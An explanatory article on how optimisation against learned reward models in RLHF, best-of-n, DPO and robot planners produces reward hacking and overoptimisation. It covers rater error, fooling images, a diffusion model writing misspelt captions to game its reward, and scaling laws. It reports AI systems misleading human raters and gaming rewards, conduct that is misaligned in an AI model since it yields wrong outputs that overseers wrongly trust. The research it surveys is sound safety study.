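# How optimisation against learned reward models exploits what human raters do not know

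## From human judgements to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers collect the judgements, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the system until its outputs score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who had three minutes to check an answer about the funding of open-access journals. The answer was wrong, but the rater accepted it because of the economic statistics in a long invented quotation. A scoring model fitted to verdicts like this one gives high scores to answers with impressive figures, and training the system on those scores makes such answers more common.

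### Collecting the judgements

Training starts from a language model that already answers questions. A model pretrained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Further training on sample questions and answers gets it to reply. The resulting model is the initial policy, a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input, or prompt.

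Developers draw two or more outputs from this policy for the same prompt and show them to a human rater. On some interfaces, raters give a score from one to five, or a thumbs up or down. Comparisons are more common, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and many developers then keep only which output the rater preferred. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

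A comparison shows only that a rater preferred one output to another. As Lambert points out, the chosen output need not be correct, and sometimes both are wrong.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an output taken together. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(a)$ for the score of output $a$. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

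$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Developers fit the reward model by choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the total before averaging if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, but 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. Correcting pairs where the scores contradict the rater's choice therefore improves the fit most.

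This procedure never checks whether an answer is correct. If 70 raters in 100 prefer $a$ to $b$, the best fit scores $a$ higher than $b$ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, whether or not $a$ is correct.

### Optimising the policy

In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The loop runs many times over. To keep the policy from drifting anywhere at all in search of a high score, developers subtract a penalty:

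$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over outputs from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the trained policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy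 from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^{*}$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so the objective is largest there.

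The value of $\beta$ strongly affects how far the policy exploits a mistake in the reward model. In a made-up case, the starting policy gives a sound, plain answer 99% of the time and a wrong answer with an invented quotation 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong answer two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and its share goes from 1% to 7%. With the same reward model, its share is 36% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.25$.

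*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in the limit, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those the starting policy could produce at all. This restriction gives little protection, since a language model assigns some small probability to almost any string of text. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the same formula as a generalised Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of the likelihood. This reading makes the weakness easy to see, because the update counts the score as evidence for an output regardless of why the output received that score. Real training runs only approximate the formula, which describes where the optimisation is heading but not how far a given run gets.

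Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). To derive this method, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for $r$, which expresses the reward in terms of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. They substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, so they can fit the policy directly to the raters' comparisons. DPO still learns from the same raters' choices, so a rater who believed the invented quotation influences the data just as much.

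An even simpler method, best-of-n, draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and gives the user the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters never change, but the selection still pushes outputs towards whatever the reward model favours. In the made-up case, where one answer in a hundred has the invented quotation and scores highest, the user has a 15% chance of getting such an answer when the system draws 16 outputs, and a 63% chance when it draws 100. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the selected outputs. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs for each prompt.

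### Three rewards and two errors

So far "reward" has meant the number that the optimiser works on. Wen and colleagues distinguish it from two others.

The true reward, $R^{*}$, is how good an output is by the standard the developers care about, such as whether a program works or an answer is correct. Finding it out typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is far too expensive to do for every output in training. The rater reward, $R_{\text{human}}$, is the score that a rater gives with the time, knowledge and view that the rater has. The training reward, $R_{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that the policy is optimised against; in RLHF it comes from the reward model. The gap between what training pushes up and what developers want then splits in two:

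$$R_{\text{train}} - R^{*} \;=\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}})}_{\text{model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{human}} - R^{*})}_{\text{rater error}}.$$

Lambert's example of model error is text that repeats rare tokens (the word fragments a language model works in). Some accident in the reward model's training can raise the score of such text, though any rater would reject it on sight. The invented quotation shows rater error, because the rater's verdict is wrong even if the reward model predicts it perfectly. The simple cases below use 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad".

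| Output | True reward | Rater reward | Training reward | Model error | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, plainly put | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare tokens, repeated | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with an invented quotation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Correct answer that the rater cannot follow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last row is easy to overlook. Rater error also lowers the score of good outputs, and training then makes them rarer.

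Showing the high-scoring output to a rater under the original conditions can distinguish the two errors. If the rater rejects it, the reward model was at fault. If the rater approves it but a slow, expert check finds it wrong, the rating was at fault. Wen and colleagues consider exploitation of the reward model alone less harmful, because people who recognise a bad output can refuse to use it. Fitting the reward model better reduces model error, but even a perfect fit would reproduce the rater error in full.

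*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between true and training reward as a single quantity, called the proxy gap. This is enough to explain why optimisation goes wrong, but a developer who has measured only the total gap cannot tell whether to improve the reward model or the human ratings.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding ten points to every output for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy either. An error in the scores therefore does harm only if it favours some answers to a prompt over others.

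Raters make errors for several reasons. Wen and colleagues list shortcuts, overlooked mistakes, and a bias towards answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Rater ignorance is the kind of error that occurs when the rater lacks something needed to judge, such as an observation, expert knowledge, time, or the chance to see later consequences.

### Rewards learned from preferences and rewards built from rules

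The reward $r$ in the penalised objective need not come from raters. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that training on human preferences and training on checkable correctness share one objective and one solution, and differ only in the source of $r$. A preference-based reward model learns its score from comparisons, while a rule-based reward computes the score from stated criteria, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, whether a final answer matches the known one, or how many items of a written rubric an output satisfies. Developers can also use a language model as the judge instead of a person.

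Large developers mostly combine these. According to Lambert, RLHF has become one stage of a longer process. It comes after instruction tuning and is used alongside reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks in subjects such as mathematics and code. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests.

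Scoring outputs with a rule removes the need to predict what raters would say, and with it one large source of model error. But the rule still measures only what the people who wrote it thought to include. Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that looks only at the final answer, so it gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same score.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

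Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. The policy does not need to intend to deceive. If invented quotations score well, multiplying by $\exp(r/\beta)$ is enough to make them more frequent. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the imperfect reward must lower the true reward.

Overoptimisation means optimising a training reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Early in training the two usually rise together, because most of what raters like really is better. Wang and colleagues attribute the later divergence to the policy producing outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, whose scores depend mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good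 once it becomes a target. A policy can engage in reward hacking well before the true reward starts to fall, when some of its gains in training reward reflect real improvement and others do not.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, though newcomers often confuse the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, because it has become better at earning the training reward, but that reward measures the wrong thing.

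Finding the turning point requires measuring the true reward, but developers often measure rater approval instead. If the reward model's errors cause the decline, approval falls too, because raters see the bad outputs and reject them. But approval can keep rising with the training reward while outputs get worse if the cause is rater error. Wen and colleagues remark that spot checks by developers may not help, because the same answers can mislead them too.

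## Inputs a classifier scores highly by mistake

A reward model can agree with raters about almost everything the policy normally produces and still be badly wrong about the outputs that training favours. Test sets usually consist of ordinary outputs. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring outputs, some of which score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

### One output in ten thousand

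Suppose that a classifier wrongly gives its top score to one output in 10,000 and judges all the others correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary outputs is 99.99%, and a test on 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of turning up no mistake at all. But the chance that $n$ independent samples contain at least one overrated output is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n},$$

which is 1% for 100 samples, about 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. If the overrated output outscores the good ones, best-of-n picks it.

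The share of a classifier's top-scoring outputs that are mistakes depends on how common excellent outputs are. For example, a classifier might give its top score to every excellent output and, by mistake, to one output in 10,000. If one output in 100 is excellent, mistakes make up only about 1% of the top-scoring outputs, and a random choice among them is usually fine. On a harder task, where only one output in a million is excellent, mistakes outnumber excellent outputs at the top by 100 to 1, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

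The penalised objective in RLHF has the same weakness. With a two-point lead and $\beta = 0.2$, even an output this rare makes up 69% of what the optimal policy produces. Reinforcement learning can also find much rarer mistakes than best-of-n, because it can work step by step towards an output that best-of-n would have to draw in one go. If a slightly odd output scores slightly too high, training makes it more common. The policy then samples variations on it, and some of these may score higher still.

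### A machine trained on smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines benevolent. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. In a book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected by asking whether the trained network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human face. If so, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard quotes the passage in his published answer, *Reply to AIRisk*.

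Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, explains why training might not prevent this. A weak machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never label one "not a smile", and the score one receives depends on how the classifier happens to generalise. By the time the machine can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh any frowns from its trainers. Tests on the weak machine would not reveal the problem either. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an earlier version of the example that uses tiny mannequins, in which Yudkowsky remarks that the scheme would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with them.

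Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. Yudkowsky answered that this objection measures a machine's stupidity by how far it departs from its programmers' goal. The machine does not receive the classifier as instructions to check against what its makers meant, because "The AI *is* the code." Hibbard (2006), replying the next day, maintained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not demonstrated a general problem. He had a point, since one bad classifier does not show that every classifier is bad. But Yudkowsky had already complained, fairly, that Hibbard could not name an algorithm without the problem.

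Hibbard had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, with people's agreement as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The revision resembles collecting fresh ratings during RLHF, which can correct a mistake after the policy starts to exploit it, provided the first instances do little harm and raters recognise them as bad.

A newer objection is that today's language models understand what people mean. They can explain that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, so a reward model built from one should score it low. This weakens the example, but a policy that accurately represents what people want will still be trained towards whatever scores well, because the objective contains only the score. Understanding helps more in the reward model, where it makes mistakes rarer. But maximising the score is safe only if mistakes are rare among the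 outputs that the search reaches. A sensible answer about molecular smiley faces doesn't show this, because the search may reach cases that nobody thought to ask about.

Even a perfect recogniser of smiles would not reliably detect happiness. If a machine paralysed people's faces into grins, raters who saw only photographs might well label those people happy. That would be rater error, whereas a high score for the molecular smiley faces is model error, because any rater would reject them.

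### Fooling images and a misspelt caption

Image classifiers gave early evidence that a search can easily find inputs a classifier scores highly by mistake. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would be classified with high confidence by networks that classified ordinary images well. The search kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly made random changes to one of these images, and the changed version replaced the stored image in any class where it scored higher.

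A network that read handwritten digits had an error rate below 1%. Yet for every digit, the search took fewer than 50 rounds to find unrecognisable images that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 kinds of object from 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. When the search changed pixels independently, the median confidence was 22% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. A version that favoured regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

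The patterned images give some idea of what the search exploited. The image that AlexNet classified as a starfish has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but no recognisable animal. An image could score highly with only features that distinguish its class from others, and repeating a feature often raised the score further.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. The retrained digit networks recognised the old fooling images, but new searches still found others after many rounds of retraining. Some images also fooled a second network with a different architecture, so a second classifier trained on the same data is not a fully independent check. AlexNet was hardest to fool about cats and dogs, which its training set covers most heavily. More data may therefore help, but Nguyen and colleagues also suggest another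 explanation, which is that an image must score higher for one breed than for many similar ones.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that exploited its reward during training. The policy was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in a series of small steps. To reward images that matched the prompt, the researchers had LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, write a short description of each image, then measured how close its meaning was to the prompt's. On prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the diffusion model learned to write a misspelt caption into the image instead of drawing the right number. Anyone who counted the animals would have noticed, but the reward depended only on what LLaVA picked up from the image, and a caption apparently worked as well as a correct count.

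### What theory rules out

Developers might hope to find a training reward that no search can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when such a reward exists. They call a training reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite order. With $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

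$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) < J_{\text{train}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the training reward can never lower the true one.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A training reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns one point in training and one from the owner. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 points in training and 1.8 from the owner. The training reward therefore ranks the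 first policy higher, while the owner's reward ranks the second higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is the same for every policy. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. But for any finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable training reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one.

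Under this definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the optimisation, since the choice of reward alone almost never guarantees safety.

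Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best available. Suppose a classifier's only mistake is to overrate an output that appears once in 10,000 samples. Its average error is tiny because the output is rare, but a policy that always produces that output gets the top score and may have the worst possible true reward. This holds however rare the output is, as long as the policy can still produce it. A rarer output is harder to find, though, because the chance of drawing it in $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its frequency.

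### Robots that open the wrong drawer, or none

A simulator records what a robot really did, so robotics researchers can measure this kind of failure directly. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. The main training reward came from Robometer, a recent general-purpose reward model that estimates from eight video frames and the instruction whether the robot succeeded. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

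| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The small rises in the last two rows are within the margin of error. The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on task completion.

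A developer who relied on the usual checks would not have noticed the problem. The success rate rose, and Robometer looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot got hardly anywhere, and these are easy to score. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and above other failures 91% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average: $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$.

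Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes rose by using the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let $p(c)$ be the probability of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer. Under weak optimisation, when $\beta$ is large,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} \approx \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r],$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so both outcomes grew at the expense of attempts that got nowhere. The reward model did not have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one.

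This rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it before training. On a second task, where the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

Robometer seems to recognise the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher. To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object the instruction did not name to its original place, then rendered the frames again and scored the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer now scored below average, and training no longer made it more common. The repair needs no labels, but it works only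 where developers can reset the scene in this way.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that searches against a reward model while it acts. The arm starts from a policy that imitates ten demonstrations. At each step, a planner generates 256 variations on this policy's next 20 actions and scores them with a reward model fitted to comparisons. It then averages the variations, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$, and takes the first action of the result. The temperature $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$, so a small $\lambda$ makes the planner favour high scores more strongly.

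For one drawer task, one of the two authors compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true ranking, could not tell 55 pairs apart, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The reward model trained on these comparisons predicted held-out comparisons with 97% accuracy, the best of any they trained. With a gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but with a hard search it never did. In one recorded run, it pulled about 10 centimetres in front of the handle without touching it. The imitating policy alone opened the drawer in 10 runs out of 10, and so did a hard search with the true reward, so the failures came from the learned scores.

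A person watching the arm pull at nothing would presumably reject the attempt, so the high score is the model's error. But gaps in the person's judgements contributed to it. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, a hard search opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result, but leaving out the 55 that the person could not tell apart brought the successes back to zero. Success depended on comparisons that showed which of two similar attempts was slightly better.

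Held-out accuracy gave no warning, because it describes the labelled clips and not the planner's proposals. Another drawer model, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, had 88% held-out accuracy, but across the proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on the damage. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scoring error across the $N$ proposals, and let $w_i$ be the weight of proposal $i$ relative to a plain average. Then

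$$\big|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}\big| \;\le\; \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2}.$$

The square root is zero when the planner weights all proposals equally, and about 16 when it picks the single best of 256. In the second case, the predicted gain can be wrong by up to about 16 times the typical error. An error that large occurs only if the reward model overrates exactly the proposal that the planner picks, but a hard search tends to pick overrated proposals.

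The safest remedy that Bakshi and Bose tested uses 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to set how hard the planner searches. With rankings based on the true return, the drawer opened in all 50 runs, but for the reward model trained on human comparisons, the rule achieved this by switching the search off. Collecting labels on the planner's own attempts helped more. When half of the 500 synthetic comparisons came from these attempts, the true return under a hard search rose from 504 to 834.

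These experiments use small networks and labels from only two people. The search did not always do harm, and on a window-opening task it improved the true return regardless of how many labels the reward model had. The number of labels mattered more on the drawer task, where Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-n. With 500 comparisons, the best-scoring of 16 actions was worse than a single random one, but with 2,000 comparisons, best-of-n beat a single action at every $n$ they tried.

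## How much optimisation a reward model withstands

On Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, a gentle search against the reward model worked, but a harder search failed. Developers would like to know in advance how much they can optimise before the gains stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this point for language models.

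### A reward model in place of the raters

Tracking small declines in quality throughout optimisation takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

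To describe these curves, they measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The square root behaves more like a distance. Shifting a bell curve by $\delta$ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but only doubles $d$. If the starting policy's gold score counts as zero, the gold scores follow

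$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name. Early gains are faster when $\alpha$ is large, and they erode sooner when $\beta$ is large.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ for reinforcement learning, so the peaks lie at

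$$d^{*}_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-n and at $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses the whole gain at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is 4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses it at $e$ times the peak distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

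For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. Selection makes that output $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit under natural logarithms) for $n = 16$ and 5.91 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. The distances $d$ are 1.35 and 2.43, so drawing about 60 times as many outputs less than doubles the distance. With made-up constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 draws and lose its whole gain at about 200 billion. A worse reward model can do damage much sooner, after 16 draws in one of Bakshi and Bose's tests.

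Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then used it to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, so it does more than fit known results. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated less well.

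### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly slowed the erosion.

More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially.

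Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. It gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and much more capable policies may behave differently.

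How much KL divergence a reward model withstands depends heavily on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and overoptimises at a much larger divergence, so a limit of 10 nats allows a different amount of optimisation under each method. Divergence can grow without affecting either score, for example when a policy picks up a new habit of wording, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

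### Four Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues explain the curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which divides Goodhart's law into four effects.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy score is an output's quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with a mean of zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of an output with proxy score $s$ is then

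$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half. An output that scores 2 above the mean is then, on average, only 1 above it in quality, and noise accounts for the other point. Expected quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises with every increase in the score, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

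The extremal effect can occur when optimisation pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. Within that range, longer answers may nearly always be better, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length either doesn't help or makes the answer worse. In other experiments, OpenAI's researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

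Length can also illustrate the causal effect. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding makes an answer longer without making it more informative. A policy that pads its answers raises the proxy score through a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In the adversarial effect, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

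"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in $\alpha$ mostly to the regressional effect and the erosion term $\beta$ mostly to the extremal one. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$ because they stay accurate further from their training data. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, but it is consistent with the robot experiments, where reward models with high held-out accuracy failed on attempts found by intensive search.

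### Human raters, and training without a reward model

The same rise and fall appears when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

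The labellers were judging short summaries of short posts, so they had enough information to spot a bad one. On a sample of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Their rejection of the overoptimised summaries therefore suggests that the reward model was wrong about them.

A later version of the reward model did well on ordinary checks. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

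Even so, the learned reward withstood more optimisation than ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When best-of-n selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and much lower. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from policies trained only on examples, but in about 50%, which is chance level, when the policies were trained on human feedback.

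Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the policy directly to the comparisons. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The runs with the weakest constraints peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

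Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

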